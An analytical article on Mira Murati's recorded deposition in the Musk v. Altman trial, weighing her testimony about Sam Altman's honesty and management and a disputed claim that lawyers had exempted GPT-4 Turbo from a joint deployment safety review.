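# Mira Murati's recorded testimony about Sam Altman's honesty in Musk v. Altman

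## The lawsuit, the witness and the rules of evidence

On May 6, 2026, jurors in a federal courtroom in Oakland, California, watched a video of Mira Murati answering lawyers' questions under oath. Murati had been chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and ran it for about three days in November 2023. Some of the questions were about Sam Altman, who was chief executive before her and returned to the job soon after. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Murati accused Altman of telling one person one thing and another person the opposite, and of sometimes deceiving her and others.

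Musk v. Altman was Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business. Musk's lawyers used Murati's testimony to support an argument about promises that Altman and others had made to Musk years earlier. The jury was not asked to decide whether Altman was a good boss, or even whether Murati's description of him was right.

### Who sued whom, and for what

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public benefit. Musk gave it about $38 million, at first in quarterly payments of $5 million and later by paying the rent on its offices. He resigned from the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion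 in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, set out this history in the January 2026 ruling that sent the dispute to trial, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (text from FindLaw).

Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024 against Altman, Brockman (now OpenAI's president) and OpenAI. By then Musk had his own AI company, xAI, and OpenAI has argued that the lawsuit is mainly meant to damage a competitor. A longer complaint that November added Microsoft as a defendant and contained 26 claims. Only two of them went to trial against OpenAI and its leaders, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop the fraud claims, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

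A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a donor who intends to create the trust. Musk argued that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI answered that he had given money for its general purposes, which is an ordinary donation and doesn't create a trust. In his unjust enrichment claim, Musk alleged that the defendants had received a benefit at his expense and wrongly kept it. Microsoft stayed in the case because Musk accused it of knowingly helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

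News reports differ on how much money was at stake. Mekelburg and Burnson give "as much as $134 billion". Courthouse News put it at $150 billion in compensatory and punitive damages, although the judge had indicated in March that she probably wouldn't allow punitive damages. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* has "tens of billions", and Fortune (2026) an "unspecified amount". The $134 billion is the top of a range that starts at $79 billion. It came from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The judge admitted the estimate but called it "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026).

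In April, Musk "irrevocably" committed to take none of the money, as Swift (2026) reported in *Musk 'irrevocably' commits not to pocket OpenAI, Microsoft disgorgement billions*, and he asked that any award go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted the court to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, so Altman's job was at stake as well as his reputation.

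Nine jurors heard the case, but their verdict was only advisory. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had the final say on whether Musk had proved his claims, and she alone would decide any remedies. Judges rarely use advisory juries, and the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). On May 18 the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their finding and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

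### Why Altman's honesty mattered

Once the fraud claims were gone, Musk no longer had to prove that anyone had knowingly lied to him. But honesty remained central because so much depended on what people had said to one another and what they had meant. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no document or contract had settled the dispute, and quoted the judge's view that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

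The most important exchange took place in September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit or left to start something of their own. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote of wanting a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission, and added, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A juror had to decide whether Altman's reply was sincere, and an opinion of his truthfulness in general would affect that decision.

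Murati's testimony could also affect whether the jury believed Musk had sued in time. The statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, and Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary since 2019. He said he sued only in 2024 because OpenAI had changed gradually and in secret while its leaders kept reassuring him, so he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. That explanation would be easier to believe if Altman had a habit of misleading people.

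Musk's lawyers sought people who would say that Altman had misled them. When they cross-examined Altman, they cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers also challenged Musk's credibility. The judge let them raise his ownership of xAI and his relationship with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, because both were relevant to it.

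Murati's testimony was indirect evidence for Musk's claims. She joined OpenAI in 2018, the year Musk left the board, so she had no part in the 2017 discussions. Her criticisms concerned Altman's dealings with colleagues, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Someone who misled colleagues about a product launch may still have been honest with a donor six years earlier. On Musk's claims, her testimony could at most make Altman a less believable witness.

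Safety provided a second, somewhat more direct connection. The founders had originally agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify about the risks of AI, because those risks could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments in pursuit of profit. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. By her reasoning for allowing the testimony about risks, a false statement by Altman about a safety review would be evidence about OpenAI's mission as well as about Altman.

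### Murati and the November 2023 removal

Murati is an Albanian-born engineer who worked at Tesla, Musk's car company, from 2013 to 2016. She joined OpenAI in 2018 as a vice president and became chief technology officer in May 2022. She led the development of products including ChatGPT. After her few days as interim chief executive, she returned to her old post, and she left the company in September 2024. In February 2025 she launched Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, and she is still its chief executive. She therefore had a commercial interest in how the public sees Altman. Her company also competes with Musk's xAI, so she can't simply be counted as on Musk's side.

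On November 16, 2023, four directors (Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, as Field recounts in the Verge article *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". By November 20 they had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Within five days of the announcement, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

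### Testimony by video

A deposition is a session before trial in which lawyers question a witness under oath. No jury is present, but the oath is as binding as in court. Murati spoke "under threat of perjury", as Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism. Lawyers for the other parties attend and can ask questions too. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from the same lawsuit, lists four law firms, one each for Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft and Sutskever. Unlike a prepared statement, testimony in a videotaped deposition can be challenged on the spot by the side it hurts.

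Jurors see only selected passages of a recorded deposition. Lawyers mark the passages they want by page and line, the other side may object, and the judge rules on any remaining disputes. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described the jurors as seeing "segments" of McCauley's deposition. Toner's ran to about an hour, and the judge warned the jurors that she would stop the video and make them stand and stretch if she saw them falling asleep, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog. The same blog describes Murati's video as dealing specifically with how OpenAI and Microsoft worked together, and as also including her remarks about Altman.

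With recorded testimony, the jury also loses the chance to watch a witness respond to a challenge at trial. Zilis testified in person after Murati's video, and her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. OpenAI's lawyers had the recordings ready. When Zilis remembered messages that she had earlier said she did not recall, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." No lawyer could challenge Murati this way in front of the jury, so any answer that was vague or that another witness had since contradicted stayed as it was.

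Press coverage does not give the exact date of Murati's deposition. A Verge column that TechYes (2026) reposted places it in 2025 and says the court unsealed parts of it, along with thousands of pages of other evidence, well before the trial. Netmart Updates' *Elon Musk Deposes Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati in Lawsuit Over Altman Ouster* (2025), a repost dated October 10, says she testified "in recent weeks". It is a poor source that gets the year of the lawsuit wrong, but if it is right about the timing, Murati testified nearly two years after Altman's removal and about a year after she left OpenAI.

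It is also unclear who asked the questions. Musk's side seems to have called the deposition, so one of his lawyers probably led it, but Harrison Dupré identifies the questioner only as "counsel" and other reporters do not name anyone. Reporters also did not explain why Murati did not testify in person. In March, Bloomberg Government still listed her as a possible live witness, along with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who did appear in person. A witness might appear by video for many routine reasons, and her absence is not evidence for or against what she said.

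The court offered the public a live stream of the trial, but the district court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) specifies audio only and prohibits recording. Press quotations from Murati's testimony are therefore what reporters managed to write down, and they sometimes disagree. In Bensinger and Babu's report, Murati said that Altman was "creating chaos", but in one of Bloomberg Government's reports, the person creating chaos among OpenAI's executives was Musk. The second version must be a slip, because Musk had left by the time Murati was an executive there, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any single report.

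### What the judge kept from the jury

Before a trial, each side can ask the judge to exclude evidence it considers unreliable or unfair. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on these requests on March 25, 2026, and several of her rulings affected what jurors could learn about Altman's dismissal.

The most important ruling largely favored Musk. After Altman's removal, OpenAI had the law firm WilmerHale investigate and announced the results in a press release. Musk asked the judge to exclude the investigation entirely, arguing that it was prejudicial and contained hearsay, and that OpenAI had been selective about which of its lawyers' confidential work to disclose. The judge allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She did not allow OpenAI's witnesses to say that a prominent firm had carried out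 an independent investigation on which the company relied, because the jury would then have needed a "mini-trial" on how good the investigation was. OpenAI therefore lost its most convenient reply to Murati, that outsiders had already looked into the affair and Altman had kept his job.

In the same ruling, the judge saw no basis for admitting five documents. Four were draft board resolutions, the press release, and two sets of emails about media coverage. The fifth was a social media post by Murati. The judge did not describe its contents, but Musk wanted it kept out, so it presumably helped OpenAI. If so, the jurors considered Murati's sworn criticism of Altman without seeing a public post of hers that weighed against it.

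OpenAI won the argument over testimony that quoted a newspaper article. In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer had quoted from a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal and return, published on March 28, 2025. Musk's lawyers said that they wanted to put only the testimony into evidence, not the article itself. The judge called this a "backdoor". The article was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody on the witness list had written the article. The judge did allow questions about an article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist in 2024.

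She told the parties to handle their other disputes in the same way. This matters for Murati in particular because journalists had for some time reported that she played a large part in Altman's dismissal, but Musk's lawyers could not simply read those reports to the jury. They needed a witness with knowledge of the events, or an admissible document from the time.

These exclusions had exceptions. If one side "opened the door" by raising an excluded subject, the other could ask the judge, out of the jury's hearing, to reconsider. Either side could also use excluded material to impeach a witness (attack their credibility) if it discussed this with the judge first.

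## What Murati said under oath about Altman's conduct

The seventh day of the trial opened with Murati's video testimony. Zilis testified next, in person, and then the jury watched Toner's deposition. Murati talked about Microsoft first. In testimony of little obvious use to Musk, she said that when OpenAI developed its GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, there was no sense that they would become commercial products.

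Murati then testified about how Altman treated her and her colleagues and about the days after his removal in November 2023, before returning to his weaknesses as a manager, which she said had persisted after he came back. Robertson and colleagues posted her answers in that order on The Verge's live blog. Reuters, Business Insider, Bloomberg and The New York Times also reported some of them. Their versions differ, sometimes in ways that change how serious the accusation is.

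### Whether Altman was honest with her

Murati gave her most direct answer about Altman's honesty when a lawyer asked whether by the fall of 2023 she perceived that Altman "was not candid with you? Truthful? Honest?" She replied, "Not always," according to Mike Isaac of The New York Times, who posted the exchange on X. Harrison Dupré quoted Isaac's post in Futurism.

The lawyer probably asked whether Altman *was* candid, truthful and honest, and Isaac probably got the wording wrong while taking notes quickly. Taken literally, Isaac's wording would mean that Altman was not always dishonest, which is a strange thing to say. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati said Altman did not always tell the truth. In practice, both readings mean roughly that Altman was honest with her some of the time.

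This is a modest accusation, because "not always" would be accurate whether Altman had one serious lapse in five years or one a week. The question covered the period up to the fall of 2023 but gave no starting date. Murati had worked at OpenAI for about five years by then, and the published quotations don't show when she began to doubt Altman.

The lawyer also asked about three qualities at once. Lawyers often object to such compound questions because a single answer doesn't show which part the witness had in mind. For example, a boss who keeps quiet about a plan that affects you isn't being candid, even if everything he tells you is true. Murati may have meant that Altman told her things that were false, that he kept things from her, or both.

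Some reporters put the accusation more strongly than Murati did in the answers they quoted. Bensinger and Babu wrote, in their own words, that Altman was at times "deceptive" with her and others. Peters (2026) wrote in The Verge article *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Altman had "lied to her", based on her answering "No" when a lawyer asked whether he had told the truth about a safety review. Lying is deliberate, and deception usually is too, but Murati used neither word in the answers these reporters quoted.

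Murati may have chosen her words carefully because she competes with Altman, or because lawyers routinely tell witnesses to answer only the question asked. Short answers are normal in a deposition, so they aren't a sign that she was reluctant or had no examples to give.

### Setting executives against each other

According to Isaac, Murati also said yes when lawyers asked whether Altman had "undermined" her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted other executives against one another.

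In the first version of the Reuters story, Murati "affirmed under questioning" that Altman had done these things. In a later version, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried, she "said" so, and a reader of that version can't tell that a lawyer supplied the words. Peters was more careful and wrote that Murati "agreed with descriptions" of Altman.

Those descriptions closely resemble the memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave to fellow directors in autumn 2023. In a passage Peters quotes, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting" them against one another. The questions in Isaac's account cover honesty, undermining and pitting, in the same order. If the lawyer was taking Murati through Sutskever's charges one at a time, she accepted two of them outright, but her answer to the most serious,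 that Altman was "not always" honest, was weaker than Sutskever's claim of a consistent pattern of lying.

Murati's agreement is also weaker evidence for the memo's claims than it seems. Field reports that, by some accounts, she had given Sutskever much of his material, so she was partly confirming her own complaints.

Murati's "yes" about being undermined is better supported than her "yes" about Altman turning other executives against one another. It concerns something that happened to her, and in another answer she said in her own words that she had been asking Altman "to lead, and lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability" to do her job. For the claim about other executives, the press reports contain little beyond the "yes". They don't name the executives, give a date or describe anything Altman did, so an outsider has nothing to check. The jury may have heard more, since reporters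 quoted only parts of a recording that lawyers had already shortened.

### "Creating chaos"

Murati was more forthcoming about Altman's habit of telling people different things. Reuters reported her as saying that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, while Business Insider reported the phrase as "a completely different thing." Slashdot excerpted the Business Insider report at length in *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

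The Reuters wording is more damaging because if Altman told two people opposite things about the same subject, he misled at least one of them, unless he changed his mind in between. Two different things can both be true. For example, a chief executive might discuss a product's technical problems with the head of research and its launch date with the head of sales. Only the transcript could show which phrase Murati used. In Business Insider's longer quotation, she also describes the effect on the people around Altman, "a very difficult and chaotic environment to work with". That complaint fits contradictions better than ordinary differences in emphasis.

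She also said that Altman had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things". According to Robertson and colleagues, he let decisions drag on or, on controversial matters, did not make them at all, and he told people what they wanted to hear. Murati called these "the big themes".

Slow decisions aren't dishonest, but they may help explain the rest of the conduct Murati described. If two executives want incompatible things and their boss would rather not choose, the easiest course is to let each believe that the boss agrees. Once they compare notes or act on what they thought they heard, they are at odds with each other and neither trusts the boss. A boss who merely disliked arguments could cause all of this, and so could one who wanted to keep the executives divided. The word "pitting" suggests the second motive, but nothing that reporters quoted from Murati shows which one she thought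 she had seen.

Even the milder explanation would have helped Musk somewhat, because a person who tells people what they want to hear might well tell a worried donor he was enthusiastic about a nonprofit without meaning it.

Murati also told the lawyers that safety was not her complaint. Business Insider quotes her as saying "it is about Sam creating chaos". The quotation includes Altman's first name, which is good evidence against the Bloomberg Government report that named Musk instead. The next sentence of that report begins by saying that Murati "also said Altman 'undermined' her", and the "also" fits best if the sentence before it was about Altman too. Murati had also used the word "chaos" about working under Altman in a 2022 list of complaints. The two men's names were easy to confuse that week. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), an earlier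 article linked in the Bloomberg Government report, opens with criticism of both, including testimony that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development.

Another phrase to be wary of is "complete chaos". It isn't in either version of the Reuters story, or in the answers that Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism quoted. The closest match is "persistent chaos", which is Bensinger and Babu's own description of Altman's leadership in the opening sentence of the earlier version. The later version doesn't include it. Anyone who attributes "complete chaos" to Murati is probably combining two separate parts of her testimony. In the sworn answers that reporters quoted, she used "chaos" and "chaotic" to describe Altman's management, and spoke of "catastrophic risk" and OpenAI "completely blowing up" when discussing the company after the directors dismissed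 him.

Murati later said, though not under oath, that the days after Altman's dismissal had looked very chaotic from the outside but that she had known at each point what she needed to do. She was speaking at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on June 4, 2026. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported the remark in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) ("Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's dismissal").

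### Why she wanted Altman back

Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had "an incredibly hard job to do" in a very complex organization. According to Field, she stood by her criticisms. But their focus on management makes them less directly relevant to Musk's lawsuit, since a charity can stay faithful to its mission even if its chief executive manages it badly.

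Her remark that the issue was not about safety is harder to reconcile with the rest of her testimony, because she also said that Altman had made a false statement to her about a safety review. She may have seen that episode as another example of Altman's word being unreliable, regardless of how risky the model was. Jurors could also see it as a safety issue, because safety reviews are less useful when executives can't rely on what their boss says about them, even if the underlying problem is one of management.

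Murati also wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Bensinger and Babu reported that she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they had dismissed him. She told the lawyers that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also said that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal.

Murati could find Altman less than honest and still want him back without contradicting herself. By her account, OpenAI might not have survived otherwise, which is a reason to prefer even a flawed chief executive. Her fear was reasonable, since 凤凰网科技 noted that more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft.

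Murati's support for Altman is still relevant to how bad his conduct was. OpenAI could fairly point out that she had worked directly under him and knew everything she later told the lawyers, and still preferred him to the directors' plan. She evidently didn't think his faults disqualified him, at least in an emergency. But her support doesn't make it any less likely that he misled her. She said the problems continued after he returned, so she had not simply changed her mind about him, and she left in September 2024.

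Murati also had reasons to stress the danger to the company. She had been the directors' choice as interim chief executive and had then worked to bring Altman back, and the threat of collapse is the best justification for that change of course. Her account has become more emphatic since the deposition, in which she spoke of a risk. At the June conference, which The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) calls her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI, she said the company would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Nobody can test that claim now, and her sworn account is easier to believe because it is more cautious.

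### Omissions, contradictions and lies

"Dishonest" can cover several kinds of conduct, and Murati's testimony is better evidence for some of them than for others.

A person can be dishonest without making a false statement, by failing to tell people things they ought to know. OpenAI's directors complained of this when they announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and Zilis testified on the same day as Murati that Altman had released ChatGPT without involving the board. Murati may have had something similar in mind when she answered "Not always", and in 2022 she had complained to Altman about learning of his concerns from other people. But in the sworn answers that reporters quoted, she gave no example of something he had hidden from her.

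She had much more to say about contradictions. Her position is a reason to take her seriously here, because a chief technology officer deals with many of the people a chief executive talks to and is well placed to notice when their stories don't match. But unless she was in the room, she would have learned what Altman said to a colleague from that colleague, who could have misunderstood him or taken a polite remark as a promise. And if Altman was talking about his own plans, or about which project he favored, a mismatch might mean only that he had changed his mind between conversations.

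Lying is the hardest to prove, because a witness has to know what Altman said, whether it was false, and whether he knew it was false and meant to mislead. Murati could testify to what he told her and could sometimes find out whether it was true, but she could only infer what he believed when he said it. Her general complaints, as reported in the press, don't support even that inference, because they don't include the date, subject or words of any particular conversation. On the safety review, however, she described a specific statement by Altman and named another executive whose account she had checked it against.

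## The disputed statement about a model's safety review

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. According to Peters, she checked with another executive, who gave her a different account, and she sent the model through the review anyway. This is the most useful accusation in her reported testimony because other people and old messages could confirm or refute the specific statement.

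### What the deployment safety board did

The deployment safety board reviewed risky models before release. OpenAI shared it with Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Lawyers in Musk v. Altman shortened the name to "DSB", Windows Central called it the "joint safety board", and the education company DeepLearning.AI called it a "joint safety committee" in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. These names almost certainly refer to the same group, because accounts of Altman's conversation with Murati use both "DSB" and "joint safety board".

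Coverage of the trial doesn't list the group's members or how many each company appointed, so it is unclear whether Altman or Murati had a vote. It also doesn't specify which models needed review, though the known cases give some idea. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the group had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one, so the group considered changes to a model as well as whole models. It was also supposed to approve limited tests, since the directors later objected that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the group's approval.

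Microsoft helped run the review but ignored it in the Indian case. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's account in The New Yorker, in which the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton says the requirement "just was kind of completely ignored". Evidently the group could not stop a release unless someone at one of the two companies submitted the model first, and a senior person could prevent that by saying the lawyers had waived the review.

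### What Altman and Kwon told her

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Altman announced it at OpenAI's developer conference on November 6, 2023, eleven days before the directors announced his dismissal. Peters calls it only "one of OpenAI's GPT models", but OpenAI's lawyer named it when she questioned Sutskever about the same episode.

Press reports don't give Altman's exact words to Murati or the date of the conversation. Afterward, she spoke to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel (its top lawyer) and is now chief strategy officer. She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing" and called this a "misalignment". She said she made sure the model went through the review, to be safe.

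A lawyer then asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth when he made the statement to her, and she answered, "No."

Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her. But Altman's statement was about a third conversation, in which the lawyers supposedly gave their opinion, and nothing in the reported testimony suggests that she was present for it. Her "No" was therefore partly an inference, which was reasonable if Kwon was the lawyer Altman meant and if Kwon told her plainly that he had not given that opinion.

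Neither is entirely certain. "Not the same thing" could mean that Kwon thought the review was necessary, that he had never been asked, or that he had given an opinion with conditions that Altman left out. If Kwon had told Altman that the model needed a review, Altman knew he was telling Murati the opposite, but if Kwon had only hedged, Altman may have simplified what he heard.

Kwon's job at the time also matters. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel during the episode. Sutskever did not remember, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. News reports from the week of Altman's dismissal already called Kwon chief strategy officer. If another lawyer was running the legal department by then, Altman could have got his answer from that person, and Kwon's disagreement would prove less.

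The Sutskever memo covers the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In that version, Altman attributed the opinion to Kwon himself, so it wouldn't help Altman if another lawyer had agreed with him. In Peters's account, however, Altman attributed it to the legal department as a whole. If Altman put the claim in writing, a screenshot of his message would show which version is right.

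### The model did go through the review

Some summaries of the testimony give the impression that OpenAI released the model without a review. Harrison Dupré (2026), for example, wrote in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Altman had told Murati the lawyers had cleared the model "to bypass" the safety board and let the company "leapfrog over certain safety protocols". This fairly describes what Altman allegedly said, but the article leaves out what Murati did next.

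Mowshowitz had made a similar assumption a year earlier. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), he wrote that "the decision not to go through the safety board here was not crazy", although he thought lying about a lawyer's opinion was "highly unacceptable". Altman may have wanted to skip the review, but according to Murati's later testimony, OpenAI did not skip it.

She had an obvious reason to say so, since it makes her the executive who did the right thing. But OpenAI's lawyers seem to agree with her. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he knew if GPT-4 Turbo "actually went through the DSB", and lawyers don't usually ask such a question unless the answer helps their client. Sutskever said he didn't know. Showing that the review took place would help OpenAI, because it would mean that Altman's statement, even if false, did not lead to an unreviewed release.

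Still, "went through" is vague. Peters doesn't report when the review took place, whether the group approved the model without changes, or whether the group finished its review before Altman announced the model. If it finished afterwards, the group would have found it much harder to demand a delay.

### Earlier accounts of the episode

The story was public well before the jury heard it. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported it in March 2025, in an excerpt from her then-forthcoming book about Altman. As Mowshowitz summarizes her account, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint review, and "the head lawyer said he did not say that". The New Yorker also reported the story in April 2026. Including the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and the former director Tasha McCauley, there are at least five accounts.

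The oldest known version of the disputed statement is in the Sutskever memo, but the memo is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in the memo's section on this episode came from Murati, and that he never spoke to Kwon about it. Asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever replied, "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it."

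McCauley's knowledge seems to have come from the same material. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a part of her deposition in which a lawyer went through the reasons for Altman's removal, including his "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need the review. McCauley agreed that this was a reason and added, "we saw screenshots to that effect". She can confirm what the directors saw and that it influenced them, but her answer doesn't suggest that she had asked Kwon or Altman about it.

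Al-Sibai notes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders. One of them may have been able to confirm this episode. But Mowshowitz writes that screenshots from Murati's Slack, the company's internal messaging service, largely supported the examples Sutskever had collected. He also guesses that Murati was a source for Hagey's article, though he says he has no inside knowledge. The article is an excerpt from the book, so the two are one account.

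Farrow and Marantz also used Sutskever's material. They compared it with notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic, and wrote that neither collection contains a "smoking gun". They describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions, any one of which a reader might dismiss, and include the charge that Altman "dissembles about safety requirements". They judge the collection as a whole harshly, but they evidently did not consider the GPT-4 Turbo episode decisive on its own.

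The New Yorker account may also have caused confusion about dates. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* (2026), a news report on the testimony, cites the magazine for the claim that Murati sent critical memos to Altman and the directors soon after this conversation, and that the directors dismissed him soon after that. But Field dates the list of complaints that Murati shared with Altman to September 30, 2022, more than a year before the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. The argument over the review can't have prompted that list, so her unhappiness with Altman began earlier. She may have written other memos in 2023.

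Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from Murati, either from her memory or from her screenshots. The screenshots are better evidence because they date from 2023, when she was still Altman's colleague and had no competing company, so she can't have invented the story for the lawsuit or to help her business. A message in which Kwon contradicted Altman would also be good evidence of what Kwon thought, whoever passed it on.

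But Murati chose what to capture, and she could capture only conversations she had access to. If Altman had discussed the review with Kwon or another lawyer beforehand, in a private exchange or in a meeting, her screenshots would omit the most important conversation even if they were genuine.

### What is missing from Altman's and Kwon's side

Peters and Harrison Dupré quote no reply from either man about the episode. Kwon's denial in Hagey's account is presumably what he told Murati when she checked, not a later statement to a reporter or under oath. Kwon still works for Altman, so he might be reluctant to call him a liar, but he could say whether he gave a legal opinion on GPT-4 Turbo and what it was.

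The closest OpenAI has come to an answer is in the questions Eddy asked Sutskever. She asked whether the review had taken place, whether Altman had "supported or opposed" it, and whether Kwon was really disturbed. A lawyer's questions aren't evidence, but these suggest OpenAI might argue that Altman never tried to stop the review and that Kwon did not see the matter as Murati did.

Sutskever said he had thought he knew Altman's position at the time, but realized in hindsight that he had known it only "through secondhand knowledge". Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He said he had instead learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters, and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

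This concession weakens the memo much more than it weakens Murati's account, because she took part in two of the conversations. It also shows how little anyone checked in 2023, since Sutskever wrote "lying" in a heading about Kwon's opinion without asking Kwon for it.

### A lie, a misunderstanding or a careless claim

Suppose Altman lied to Murati, telling her the lawyers had waived the review when he knew they had not, because he wanted the model out in time for the developer conference. Then there should be either a message in which a lawyer told him the model needed a review, or no sign that he had raised the question with the lawyers. He would probably also have been annoyed, or have objected, when Murati submitted the model anyway.

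This explanation is weakened by how easily Murati could expose such a lie. She could ask Kwon, and she did. People do tell lies of this kind, especially if they are used to colleagues taking their word, and Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern" of lying. But using that pattern to settle this case would be circular, because Sutskever used this case as evidence of the pattern. He also used the word "lying" broadly. When Eddy asked him what the lying had been in another episode, he said that Altman had told him and a colleague "conflicting things" about how the company would be run.

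Altman may instead have misunderstood legal advice. For example, a lawyer might have said that the agreement with Microsoft did not strictly require a new review of an updated GPT-4, but that OpenAI would be wise to hold one. Altman could have heard only the first half and repeated it. GPT-4 had been on the market since March 2023, and even Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to be dismissed, didn't find it crazy to skip the review of the new version. Murati's word "misalignment" fits this explanation quite well, though executives also use such words to be polite about something worse.

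If Altman simply misunderstood, there should be an earlier conversation between him and a lawyer, with wording that a busy person could take two ways. Kwon would then probably have corrected Altman's version rather than deny having said it. In Hagey's account, Kwon did deny it, which counts against a simple misunderstanding unless Altman had spoken to a different lawyer. The group's earlier reviews of GPT-4 enhancements also count against it. Altman had told the directors about those reviews, so he had little reason to assume that an upgrade was exempt.

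The remaining possibility is that Altman was careless. He may have wanted to release the model, assumed that the lawyers had no objection, and presented his assumption as their decision without noticing that he was doing so. Even if he sincerely believed that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, his statement would still have been false, because he claimed to have a legal opinion that he didn't have. Many people would call that a lie too.

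If this is what happened, the records should show little or no discussion with the lawyers, considerable pressure to meet the launch date, and no serious resistance once Murati had checked. This explanation would fit her general complaint that Altman told people what they wanted to hear and gave different people different accounts. It would also explain why he would say something so easy to disprove.

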